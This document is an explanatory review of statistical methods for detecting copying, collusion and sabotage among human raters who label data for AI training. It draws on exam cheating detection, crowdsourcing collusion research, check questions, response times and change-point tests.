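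This is unusually good evidence about false positives because it comes from real students rather than simulated ones. But students in different rooms mostly had different teachers, while classmates may have learned the same misconceptions from the same lessons. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a similar education can make honest answers alike. The false positive rate could therefore be higher within a classroom, where examiners would use the index, than in the table.

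When the researchers applied conditional omega to students in the same room, it usually flagged fewer pairs where the government supervised the exam than where schools supervised their own students. It also flagged far fewer pairs in October than in May. Everyone took the same subject at the same time in May, but only a third of the students did in October, so they had fewer people to copy from. Both patterns suggest the index was detecting real copying, since shared teaching alone would not produce them. But the groups of schools were different and supervision did not seem to be randomly assigned, so other differences may have contributed.

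### What the Colombian authorities did with the flags

Icfes, the institute that runs Colombia's national exams, required more than a high match count before it punished anyone. In a bulletin about its school-leaving exam, Icfes (2016) explained that two students became suspects only if they shared an unusual number of right answers, wrong answers and blanks. The evidence had to come from at least two subjects, and the students had to have sat close enough to see each other's work. Two students with perfect scores could never be suspects. Students who were punished received no exam result and were banned from retaking the exam for one to five years.

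Icfes put the chance of a wrongful accusation at one in a million. Two independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would give that figure, but results from two exam subjects are not independent if the same students share a school, a study group or a similar way of guessing. The seating requirement helps prevent accusations based on coincidences between strangers, but it helps much less when friends with similar answers sit together.

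Icfes' *Resolución 161 de 2017* (2017) set out more detailed filters. The institute used an item response model to compare everyone at an exam site with everyone else there, then discarded any pair whose shared wrong answers made up 20% or less of the test. This protected good students who agreed because they knew the material. It also missed anyone who copied from a source with at least 80% right, since the source had too few wrong answers for the pair to exceed the 20% threshold.

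Another filter excluded people who had chosen the same option on at least 70% of the questions. Two students who both answer "C" to almost every question will match on most questions even if neither copied. Careless raters who always pick the first response would match in the same way.

### From pairs to groups

Some cheating involves far more than two people. Jara and colleagues found 17 students in one room who gave identical answers to all 15 questions on a test form and got only 6 of them right. Thirteen students from one room had identical answers on two forms. We can see that something was wrong in such cases without a statistical model, but most groups will be harder to spot.

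Cluster analysis looks for groups of test takers who cheated together by linking any two people whose similarity exceeds a cutoff. A loose rule puts someone in a group if they are linked to any one member, while a strict rule requires links to all members. The loose rule can find people who shared only part of the answers, but it can also group innocent people with cheaters. If A cheated with B, and C resembles B by chance, all three end up in one group.

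A room of 30 honest students contains 435 pairs. With a false positive rate of 1 per 1,000 pairs, the chance of at least one false link is about 35%. If false links are independent, the chance of a false group of three is about 1.2% under the loose rule and four in a million under the strict rule. A good class with a shared teacher violates the independence assumption because the teaching makes many pairs more similar at once.

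A group of cheaters can also be obvious when most of its pairs go unflagged. Suppose ten people all used the same answers, and the index has only a 21% chance of flagging any two of them, as in the earlier example with 30% copied. They form 45 pairs, so we would expect nine or ten to be flagged, compared with 0.05 if the ten were honest. If pairs are flagged independently, each person has an 88% chance of being flagged with at least one other.

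In the exams that Romero and colleagues studied, Icfes used a simpler rule for whole rooms. If more than 60% of the students in a room were flagged for copying, everyone in the room had to resit the exam under stricter supervision. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, the researchers still found that a high proportion of rooms exceeded this threshold, though the proportion fell sharply between May and October. Icfes compared the results with what it knew of schools' reputations for honesty and found them consistent, but did not let the researchers publish the comparison.

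In a room of 30 with 19 flagged students, the rule would make the other 11 resit as well. This is unfair to the honest students, but losing a day to another exam harms them much less than a ban would, so weaker evidence can justify a resit. An AI company can similarly have other raters redo a suspicious batch without accusing anyone.

Under a later rule, *Resolución 794 de 2016* (2016), Icfes withheld a school's results in a subject if fewer than 60% of its students still had valid results after copy detection. If this happened in two or more subjects, Icfes published none of the school's results. It explained that with so few valid results, the remaining students were too unrepresentative for its scoring model.

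### Screening people before comparing pairs

Another way to reduce false accusations is to compare only people who already look suspicious. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated a room of 150 people taking a 30-question test, in which weak students copied 10%, 40% or 60% of the answers of someone sitting beside or in front of them. They first screened everyone for odd answers, then compared only the flagged people's answers with those of their immediate neighbours, using omega or the generalized binomial test at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

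They tried three screens: the person-fit statistics l_z and l_z*, and the Kullback-Leibler index. The index measures how much a person's estimated ability has changed between two sets of answers, such as an earlier honest test and the current one. The table gives omega's false positive rates for very weak students in the condition where omega did best without a screen.

| Screen before omega | False positive rate |
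|---|---|
| None | 1.85% |
| l_z | 1.0% |
| l_z* | 0.71% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.001% |

Some reduction is inevitable, because an honest person now has to fail two tests instead of one. The Kullback-Leibler result looks too good to expect in practice. Uçar and Doğan used the index to compare people's abilities with and without the simulated copying, so it had almost nothing to flag in honest people, whose answers were the same both times. On a real exam, honest students' performance also varies from day to day.

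Uçar and Doğan also report that screening generally increased power, and that the generalized binomial test after the Kullback-Leibler screen caught the most copiers. However, they tested each copier against one chosen neighbour without a screen and against up to three after a screen, which gave each copier more chances of being flagged. If the comparisons and the cutoff stay the same, adding a screen can't catch anyone whom the similarity test alone would miss, because a screen only removes suspects. Their article also gives conflicting accounts of whether l_z and l_z* increased or reduced the power of the generalized binomial test.

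On the licensing exam that Gorney and colleagues analysed, l_z* missed 35 of the 48 probable cheats. If the testing programme had used l_z* as a first-stage screen, those 35 would never have been given a similarity test, however closely their answers matched.

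## Finding raters who act together

Several saboteurs working together can outvote honest raters even when the honest raters agree. Their cooperation may expose them, because their labels will match more often than expected even if each person's labels look ordinary. Answer-copying indices test for this, but a choice between two responses provides much less evidence of copying than an exam question does.

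### Two options leave few distinctive matches

On the exam question with four options, a match on the rarest wrong answer was 33 times as probable with copying as without it. A preference label has only one wrong option, so everyone who makes a mistake makes the same one. Suppose two raters each match the consensus label 80% of the time and make their errors independently. If one gives the wrong label, the other has a 20% chance of giving it too, so coordination makes that match only 5 times as probable. Coordination makes a match on the right label 1.25 times as probable.

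These two raters will both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. On 200 shared items, they will match 136 times on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. An index with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag the pair at about 157 matches. Two saboteurs would have to coordinate about 64 labels to have an even chance of reaching that number, because about two-thirds of those labels would have matched anyway. On a 200-question exam where honest candidates match on 40% of questions, the cutoff is about 102 matches, and copying about 36 answers gives an even chance of reaching it.

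With fewer shared items, the index misses all but the heaviest coordination.

| Shared items | Expected matches | Matches needed for a flag | Coordinated items for an even chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6 | 20 | 19 |
| 50 | 34 | 44 | 30 |
| 100 | 68 | 83 | 46 |
| 200 | 136 | 157 | 64 |

Two raters who share fewer than 18 items could not be flagged even if they agreed on every one, and many pairs share far fewer than that. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a preference dataset with 10,461 comparisons, four raters per comparison and about 180 comparisons per rater. An average pair of raters in that dataset shares only about two items.

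Errors that two raters share, judged against the consensus, are stronger evidence than matches in general. Two honest raters would both be wrong on only 8 of 200 items on average, so 19 shared errors would justify a flag at the same false positive rate. Saboteurs would have an even chance of reaching 19 with about a dozen coordinated wrong labels. Counting shared errors requires a reliable consensus from the other raters of those items, and honest raters' errors must be independent. If honest raters are right 95% of the time on half of the items and 65% on the other half, they still match the consensus 80% of the time overall, but about 4% of honest pairs would reach 19 shared errors and about 2% would reach 157 matches. The index therefore needs to account for difficulty, which is hard with three labels per item.

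Pooling the evidence from a whole group can make up for the lack of shared items, but only if the company already knows whom to suspect. In the earlier example, 1,000 raters label 300 items each, with three random raters per item. Twenty conspirators would form 190 pairs, which would share about 114 items in total. If the conspirators always agreed, they would match on all 114, while honest raters would match on about 78. A group picked in advance would almost never agree that completely by chance. But there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 people from 1,000, so many groups of 20 honest raters will agree just as completely by luck. A tip that 20 particular people know each other could therefore help more than any search through the labels.

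### Crowd workers who admitted colluding

The clearest evidence from real collusion comes from paid product ratings. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses data from an e-commerce company on 123 people who scored 20 tasks from 1 to 10. Thirty-six of them later admitted colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. The colluders had not submitted identical scores, presumably to avoid detection.

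The researchers' method subtracts each task's average score, measures how similar each pair's remaining scores are, and flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. It flagged 95% of the colluders, and 86% of the people it flagged were colluders. These figures imply that it also flagged about six of the roughly 85 others, a false positive rate of 7%, although some of the six may have colluded without admitting it.

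The ten-point scale probably explains much of this success. With only two options, a pair would have to agree on all 20 tasks to reach the 1-in-1,000 cutoff in the table. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that on tasks with right answers, their method may flag people for answering correctly.

These workers wanted to be paid without doing the work, and did not seem to care what the ratings were. Their ratings still shifted the average score by at least 5% on half of the tasks and by 18% on the worst one. The researchers expect malicious groups instead to rate most products close to the average and save extreme scores for a few targets, so the 95% may not apply to saboteurs.

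### Agreement that accuracy cannot explain

A more general approach asks whether each rater's accuracy can account for all the agreements in the data. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, write the chance that raters j and k agree on a two-option task as

P(agree) = 1 − e_j − e_k + 2e_j e_k + 2c_jk

Here e_j and e_k are the two raters' error rates, and c_jk is the covariance of their errors, which measures how much they tend to err on the same items. If honest raters are equally likely to err on every item, their covariance with everyone else is zero. With error rates of 20% and zero covariance, the formula gives the 68% from the earlier example. If two raters each agree with everyone else 68% of the time but with each other 85% of the time, error rates alone cannot produce this pattern, and their covariance must be 0.085.

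The company observes only the agreements, so it has to solve for the error rates and covariances together. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that there is at most one solution if slightly more than half of the raters are honest in this sense. If exactly half are, there can be two solutions, each treating a different half as the honest one. The method allows for colluders who coordinate perfectly, but it assumes that honest raters make errors independently. That is a strong assumption, because in practice honest raters tend to find the same items difficult.

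*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) estimates how often each pair of raters colludes. If two raters collude on a share H of their items and otherwise agree with probability p, they agree overall with probability H + (1 − H)p. A pair that would agree 68% of the time without colluding but agrees 78% of the time would have an H of about 0.31. The method adds a penalty for every pair with an H above zero, to keep small chance differences from being counted as collusion.

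Song and colleagues simulated ten workers who all labelled the same two-option tasks, with honest workers right 70% of the time. When three colluders gave wrong labels on half of the tasks and worked honestly on the rest, a standard model that scores each worker separately did poorly, but the pairwise model inferred the true labels very well. When the three gave wrong labels on every task, the standard model was good enough, because it could identify each of them as always wrong. The simulation favoured the pairwise model, because every pair of workers shared every task, up to 1,000 of them.

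Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for groups directly. Their method has five steps:

1. Calculate how often each pair of raters agrees, and arrange the results in a square table with one row and one column per rater.
2. Separate the table's regular pattern from scattered irregularities. If honest raters agree only because they are all responding to the true label, a few numbers per rater explain all their agreements (four numbers when there are two options). This step also fills in estimates for pairs that share no items.
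3. Try to rebuild each rater's column by combining the columns of other raters. This works well among honest raters, so the method groups people whose columns help to rebuild each other's, and ends with two groups.
4. Use side information to decide which group is honest. This can be one rater whom the company trusts, or the assumption that most raters are honest.
5. Combine the suspects' labels into a single vote, and count it alongside the votes of the honest group.

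They simulated 60 annotators labelling 5,000 items with three possible labels. Each annotator labelled about a fifth of the items, so an average pair had 200 items in common. Some adversaries gave the same wrong label on a chosen share of the items and the true label on the others. The method identified them almost perfectly, even with only one trusted annotator. Other adversaries imitated honest mistakes on the rest of their items. The method could find them when they were numerous or corrupted many items. When 30% of the annotators were adversaries of this kind but corrupted only a small share of the items, it put everyone in one group and detected none of them.

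Traganitis and Giannakis also turned some of the annotators in six real datasets into simulated adversaries. They measured the accuracy of the final labels, but not how many adversaries the method caught. The method usually produced more accurate labels than the alternatives, but on some datasets its accuracy dipped when 10% of the annotators were adversaries. They suggest that the grouping step may work less well when one group is much smaller than the other. This is a concern for AI training, where saboteurs could do damage even if they made up only 0.5% to 5% of raters.

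Reputation methods penalize raters for disagreements instead of modelling their accuracy. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proposes two versions. In the simpler one, each side of a disputed item gets one penalty point, which the raters on that side share equally. If four raters choose A and one chooses B, the one who chose B gets a full point and the others get a quarter each. A rater's score is their average penalty.

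Colluders can evade this version by outnumbering the honest raters on the items they attack. The other version gives each side's full point to one person, choosing people so that the points are spread as evenly as possible, and then adds up the points. A small group that disputes many items therefore accumulates many points, even on items where it wins the vote.

On five real datasets, removing up to ten of the most penalised workers improved the accuracy of the inferred labels by 9.8% on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported whichever number of removals worked best, which a company without the true labels could not know. The datasets also had no known saboteurs.

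### When colluders are the majority

The methods differ in how many colluders they can tolerate.

| Method | Colluders tolerated | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | At most 48 of 100 | Honest raters err equally often on every item |
| Traganitis and Giannakis, honest majority | Up to half | Honest raters' errors are independent |
| Traganitis and Giannakis, one trusted rater | In principle, all but five when there are two options | As above, and the grouping step must work |
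| Song and colleagues | Five of ten in simulations | The five must not lie on every task |
| KhudaBukhsh and colleagues | Half in the main simulations, two-thirds in another | Colluders copy each other's scores closely |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | A minority | Most raters are honest |

The limits are similar for methods that only try to recover the right labels. In a simulation with 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts, *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) found that two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until about 35% of the pool were adversaries. A weighted majority vote did worse than a simple one once adversaries made up about 30%.

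Colluders who are a small minority of the workforce can still be the majority of raters on particular items. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if colluders outnumber honest raters on every item and are always wrong, both a majority vote and the standard Dawid-Skene procedure will get every item wrong. They also show that a group of colluders can sometimes copy the pattern of an equally large group of honest raters so well that one can only guess which group is honest. For example, if one honest rater and one saboteur label the same items and always disagree, nobody can tell from their labels which of them is honest.

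Random assignment makes it much harder for colluders to become the majority on an item. In the project with 1,000 raters, 20 colluders who could choose their own items could supply two of the three labels on 3,000 of the 100,000 items. With random assignment, two or more of them would label the same item on only about 113 items. Colluders might also agree on a rule in advance. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) gives the example of workers who answer −1 on tasks with odd ID numbers and +1 on tasks with even ones, and recommends shuffling the IDs. Raters could still agree on a rule based on the content, such as always preferring the worse answer about a certain company.

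The methods above can detect collusion without true labels by assuming an honest majority or trusting one rater, so *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes too far in stating that this is impossible. But if colluders may be the majority, a company needs some independent source of truth. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) uses a few verified labels to remove workers from a mostly adversarial crowd. Its method still works if it removes some good workers, as long as it always removes a larger share of the bad ones.

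Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a manager can pick out most of the good items in a collection even if most raters are adversaries. The manager has to check only a small number of items, which does not grow with the size of the crowd. The guarantee is less practical for the raters. If half of the raters are reliable, half of the items are good, and the manager accepts a selection with 10% bad items, the formula gives about 200 checks for the manager but 160,000 ratings for each rater, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

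### Honest raters who agree too often

Raters who took the same training may have learned to misread a rule in the same way, and people from the same culture may share views about what is offensive. Suppose two such raters reject the consensus on one kind of content, which makes up 20% of their items, and match it on everything else. They agree with each other on every item, so a similarity test could not distinguish them from raters who colluded on all their answers.

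Jagabathula and colleagues found possible dissenters among the workers their methods removed. Some were accurate on only one of two types of item, such as positive or negative tweets, and the researchers suggest that the judgments may have been subjective. Comparing such raters with others from the same training group or country would be fairer, but a company that hires through a contractor may not know who those others are.

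Raters who use the same chatbot can agree even more closely. In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media on OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI. One contractor said that people use it "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies people for AI training. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

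An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools because they are unreliable. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the people they review, who could then hide their AI use more easily. A reviewer who looks for AI-style wording has little evidence if the only output is a choice between A and B.

Cox's account does not show what share of raters use chatbots, and the available measurements are from 2023 and cover writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. Using keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% on another summarising task. Asking workers not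 to use AI and making it harder to use, such as by disabling copy and paste, cut the share roughly in half.

These figures may be a poor guide to rating work in 2026. Chatbots have improved a great deal, and disabling copy and paste does not stop a rater from typing a chatbot's one-letter answer. But choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot. If 30% of 1,000 raters used the same chatbot for all their labels, they would form 44,850 pairs with suspiciously similar answers, and a few real conspirators would be hard to find among them.

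### Telling a shared chatbot from a conspiracy

A company can run the suspected chatbot on the same items and check whether its labels explain the agreement. Zhang and colleagues developed a score for this that uses only items the company's chatbot labeled the same way, and measures how much more often a rater agrees with others on the same item than on different items.

For example, take the items where the chatbot prefers response A. Suppose A is better in 75% of them and honest raters are right 80% of the time. Honest raters will then choose A on 65% of these items. Two honest raters' labels match 68% of the time on the same item but only 54.5% of the time on two different items, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. Someone who copies the chatbot always chooses A, so their labels match an honest rater's 65% of the time in both comparisons, and the difference is zero.

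Zhang and colleagues tested the score by replacing some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats, which copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference dataset, a randomly chosen genuine rater scored better than a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four older methods and 50% for chance. The score was also more stable as the mix of cheats changed. However, some genuine raters scored below the average cheat, so a low score alone would be weak grounds for dismissing a rater.

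The company needs to know which chatbot to run, but when Zhang and colleagues used one model to check for labels from another, much of the suspicious agreement often remained. The score is also less reliable against people who form their own judgment and then combine it with the chatbot's answer. The researchers call this malicious rather than lazy. They did not test the score on saboteurs who had agreed on wrong labels.

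A simpler comparison could help separate chatbot users from such saboteurs. When two raters reach the cutoff of 157 matches on 200 items, the company could check how often its chatbot gives the label they agreed on. The table shows the share of the pair's matches on which the chatbot would give the same label, assuming that it is right 80% of the time, makes its errors independently of people, and always gives the same answer to the same question.

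| Explanation for the 157 matches | Chatbot agrees with the pair's shared label |
|---|---|
| Luck | 76% |
| Both raters copied the chatbot on 64 items | 86% |
| Both raters agreed to give the wrong label on 64 items | 53% |
| Both raters agreed to choose the response the chatbot rejects on 64 items | 45% |

Raters who misread a rule in the same way could also produce a figure near 53%, so a low figure does not prove sabotage. The comparison would also fail if the chatbot had the bias the saboteurs wanted to introduce, because their wrong labels would then look like ordinary chatbot use.

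## Leaked check questions, response times and sudden changes

Examiners often can't distinguish cheating from innocent explanations using answers alone, so they also use other evidence, such as which questions leaked, how long each answer took and whether a person's performance changed partway through. An AI company can collect similar evidence about its raters, but this means watching them more closely.

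### Performance on leaked and secure questions

A candidate who has seen some of the questions in advance should do better on them than on the rest of the exam. To test for this, an examiner estimates the candidate's ability twice, once from the questions that may have leaked and once from the secure ones, and calculates

z = (θ_L − θ_S) / √(SE_L² + SE_S²)

θ_L and θ_S are the two estimates, and SE_L and SE_S are their standard errors. The examiner compares abilities instead of percentages because the leaked questions may be easier or harder than the others. Suppose a candidate's estimated ability is 1.2 on the leaked questions, with a standard error of 0.3, and 0.1 on the secure ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The first estimate would put the candidate in the top 12% of the population and the second near the middle. But z is only 2.2, just short of the 2.33 needed for a false positive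 rate of 1%.

*Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests* (Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues, 2020) studied the same formula for job applicants who take an unsupervised test at home and then a shorter supervised one. The simulations used 20 questions at home and 10 under supervision. Four of the five statistics compared flagged close to the nominal 1% of honest applicants. Power was poor when cheating had raised an applicant's apparent ability by only 0.5, but improved with larger gains.

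The comparison also depends on knowing which questions leaked. Belov (2016), in *Comparing the Performance of Eight Item Preknowledge Detection Statistics*, ran simulations that varied the test type, the cheaters' abilities and the accuracy of the list of leaked questions. According to LSAC, errors in the list hurt all eight statistics more than the other two factors did. Such errors are hard to avoid because different groups of candidates may have seen different questions.

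For example, suppose a candidate gets 54 of 60 leaked questions right but only 42 of 60 equally difficult secure ones. Comparing the two proportions gives a z of 2.7, enough to flag the candidate at the 1% level. If the candidate had seen only half of the leaked questions, they would get about 48 of the 60 right, and z would fall to 1.3.

*Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* applied a more elaborate model to real exams from 2009 to 2011. The students flagged by the model did much better on exposed questions than on unexposed ones, while the others did about equally well on both. This contrast is partly built in, because the model flags students based on this difference. The estimated share of students with advance knowledge ranged from 1.2% to 3.7%, but the standard deviations were nearly as large as the estimates. Able students were harder to detect, since they would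 have answered many of the exposed questions correctly anyway.

Detection is easier when much of the exam has leaked. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method that updates the probability of cheating after every answer. It had a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, but 15 of the 28 questions had leaked.

If nobody knows which questions leaked, the examiner can search for the leaked questions and the cheats together, using the method proposed in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019). It attributes every departure from its model of normal answering to advance knowledge, so the paper advises further investigation before anyone acts on a flag. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* suggests that people may need a retest if their estimated ability changes significantly when the examiner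 leaves out the suspicious questions.

### Check questions that raters recognise

In a rating job, the closest thing to a leaked exam question is a check question that raters have learned to recognise. A saboteur can answer these questions honestly and mislabel the rest. A company can use the same statistical test, with old check questions in place of the leaked ones and new check questions in place of the secure ones. The result means something different, because an exam cheat's score on leaked questions overstates their ability, while a saboteur's score on old check questions shows their real ability. The saboteur's lower score on new check questions shows how they label the rest of their work.

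*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) reports simulations based on records from a real crowdsourcing platform. In these simulations, workers who pooled their knowledge of check questions could neglect much of the other work and still score well enough to stay on the job.

A company can defend against leaks by rotating the check questions and continually replacing them. Rotation alone made no significant difference in these simulations, probably because the set of questions was too small. A larger set might help, but increasing it from 4.4% to 12.4% of all questions would have added about 54% to the cost of the job. Checco and colleagues think the ideal solution is a constant supply of new questions, although this takes careful design. They also recommend keeping workers for longer, because each new worker must pass an initial assessment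 that exposes more check questions. For preference labels, a company could make new check questions by adding a clear factual error to a copy of a good response.

Secret check questions can still miss a saboteur. They need unambiguous answers, so they mostly test raters on clear-cut tasks, while wrong labels do the most damage on close calls. They can also miss a saboteur who targets one topic. If 5% of tasks are on that topic, a rater who gets 20 randomly chosen check questions has a 36% chance of seeing none about it. A company that suspects a particular topic can write extra check questions about it.

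The only personal data that check questions require is a record of each rater's answers. But Checco and colleagues argue that the questions are a form of surveillance, because workers never know when the company is testing them, and a few answers can affect their pay and chances of future work. They cite research that links electronic monitoring to lower trust in management.

### How long an answer should take

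A ten-second answer may be suspicious on a long task and normal on a short one. Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, uses a lognormal model to separate the person's speed from the time the item demands:

log T = β − τ + ε

T is the time the person takes, β is the item's time intensity, and τ is the person's speed. The random variation ε has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/α, where α can differ between items.

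Suppose a task typically takes a rater of average speed 60 seconds, and α is 2. A rater with a speed of 0.5 typically takes 36 seconds. An answer after 10 seconds is 3.6 standard deviations faster than expected for the average rater, but only 2.6 for the faster one. The model therefore makes some allowance for naturally quick raters, whereas a simple time limit can, as Checco and colleagues warn, exclude workers who do good work quickly.

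*Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling* (2014) gives two examples of behavior that response time models can flag: a quick correct answer to a difficult question, which may mean that the person had seen it before, and a series of very quick answers, which may mean that they were guessing. In *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Guo (2008) used people's right and wrong answers as well as their response times to improve the estimates of their speed, and demonstrated the method on data from the GMAT, a business school admission test. Xin, Qin and Dong, in *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data*, found that people had to know at least 20% of the questions in advance for speed-based tests to identify them accurately.

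Response times can also help find the leaked questions themselves. Van der Linden and Belov's *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* counts the correct answers to a question from people with suspicious response times. In their examples, the test detected leaks of the more difficult and discriminating questions almost perfectly, even when no more than ten people had seen them. An AI company could use this test to decide which check questions to retire, but it may work less well on check questions because they usually have clear-cut answers.

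The model assumes that each person works at a constant speed, so a rater who suddenly starts to rush will stand out. But it may miss a rater who spends ten seconds on every task, because it will estimate a very high speed for that person. To catch this rater, the company would have to compare speeds between raters or check whether the rater takes longer on long responses than on short ones.

Response times are much less useful against a saboteur who works at a normal pace. Someone who guesses or copies can skip the reading, but a saboteur has to read both responses to know which is better. Choosing the worse one then takes no longer than choosing honestly. Even if the reversal added two seconds to a 60-second task, the answer would be only 0.07 standard deviations slower than expected. Over 100 reversed labels, their average time would still be less than one standard error from normal, and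 the company wouldn't know which labels to average.

To use these models, a company has to record when each task appears and when the rater submits an answer. Most systems can do this easily, but the record also shows when people work and take breaks, and may reveal an illness or disability that slows them down.

### Keystrokes and mouse movements

Some platforms can record much more. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) describes monitoring the quality of crowd workers' labels using the timing of their mouse clicks, scrolling, key presses and changes of focus. A rater who never scrolls to the end of a long response can't have read all of it.

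In 2025, Duolingo researchers described using keystrokes from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home, to detect copy-typing, in which a test taker types out text from another source, and to identify cheating rings. Typing rhythm varies from person to person, so very similar rhythms under different names can suggest that one person is taking the test for several others. Human proctors review these signals along with audio and video recordings and make the final decision.

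*Behavioral Biometrics for Remote Exam Integrity* reports that two methods of analysing keystrokes each detected 83% of the cheating cases in its test, and a third detected 67%. Adding up the scores from all the methods detected every case. The researchers present keystroke analysis as a less intrusive alternative to camera monitoring.

A preference label may require only one click, which leaves no typing to analyse. If raters also have to explain their choices, their typing could show that they copied the explanation or that someone else is using their account. Typing patterns would reveal little about a saboteur who makes up a false explanation and types it normally.

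Keystroke data is also more privacy-sensitive than response times, because it may identify the same person across different accounts and employers. Sanz and colleagues note that security measures such as keystroke analysis, webcams and fingerprint scans can be intrusive and provoke negative reactions from candidates.

### When a rater's agreement falls

A rater's overall agreement rate can hide a sudden fall. Suppose a rater labels 50 tasks a week that have reliable consensus labels, and normally agrees with 40 of them. The company wants to notice a fall to about 30. A cumulative-sum test takes the halfway point, 35, and updates a running total each week:

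C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + 35 − A_t)

A_t is the number of agreements in week t. A bad week raises the total and a good week lowers it, but never below zero.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements out of 50 | 41 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 39 | 40 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

If the company sets the alarm at 8, it goes off in week 8, the second week after the change. A rater whose true agreement rate stays at 80% would set it off only about once in 18,000 weeks, which means about three false alarms a year in a workforce of 1,000. But if the rater had started to reverse 5% of their labels, their expected number of agreements would have fallen only from 40 to 38.5, and the total would rarely have risen above zero.

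A change-point test uses the whole record instead. It splits the record at each possible week and measures how much better two agreement rates fit the labels than one. The best split here is after week 6, with 80% agreement before and 60% after. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the increase in the log probability of the labels, is 23.5. Testing nine splits requires a stricter cutoff than testing one, but even a cautious cutoff at the 1% level would be only about 10.6. The test also estimates when the change happened, so the company knows which labels to recheck.

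How unusual such a fall is depends on how steady honest raters are, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the accuracy of crowd workers who had each completed more than 100 tasks changed very little over time. But in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), some workers' accuracy on a particular set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Some sets may have been harder than others, so a company should compare the rater with others who did the same tasks.

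People's performance can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined annotators who each labelled 200 images and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. Some appeared to have stopped trying. One was nearly perfect for most of the session, but declined in the second half and then partly recovered. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points and Its Application to Time Pressure* (2024) lists time pressure, fatigue and disengagement as possible causes of changes in how people answer exam questions.

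A fall after week 6 could have several causes, and other records may help to separate them. A tired rater may recover after a break. If the company issued new guidelines that week, other raters' labels should have changed too, and this rater may have missed the update. If the rater sold the account, the new user's speed and typing would probably differ from the old user's. *A Latent Variable Model for Response Times with Individual-Specific Change-Points* (2026) allows each person's response times to change at a different point, which could help with this comparison. A saboteur might keep the same speed and typing while the labels get worse, but so might an honest rater who has misunderstood a new rule. Looking for sudden changes will miss a saboteur who gives wrong labels from the first day.

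These tests need a dated record of each rater's work over weeks or months. Such a record can reveal a difficult period in a rater's life, and the rater may have to disclose private circumstances to explain a fall in quality.

### Giving raters the same task twice

A company can also hide repeats of earlier tasks among new ones and check whether the rater gives the same label again. This requires no answer key. If a rater chooses the better response with probability p and judges the task afresh each time, the two labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)².

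| Rater | Chance of choosing the better response | Chance that the two labels match |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, on clear tasks | 90% | 82% |
| Honest, on close calls | 60% | 52% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses a random quarter of labels, on clear tasks | 70% | 58% |
| Reverses every label, on clear tasks | 10% | 82% |

With 50 repeats of clear tasks, an honest rater would repeat their earlier label about 41 times, compared with 29 for one who reverses a random quarter of their labels. But a saboteur who reverses every label, or every label on a single topic, is as consistent as an honest rater. Repeats of close calls are of little use, because honest raters are almost as inconsistent on them as people who choose at random.

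Checco and colleagues mention a related check that crowdsourcing projects occasionally use, which tests whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This check has the same weakness, since a saboteur who reverses every choice will pass it by consistently ranking the three responses in the opposite order.

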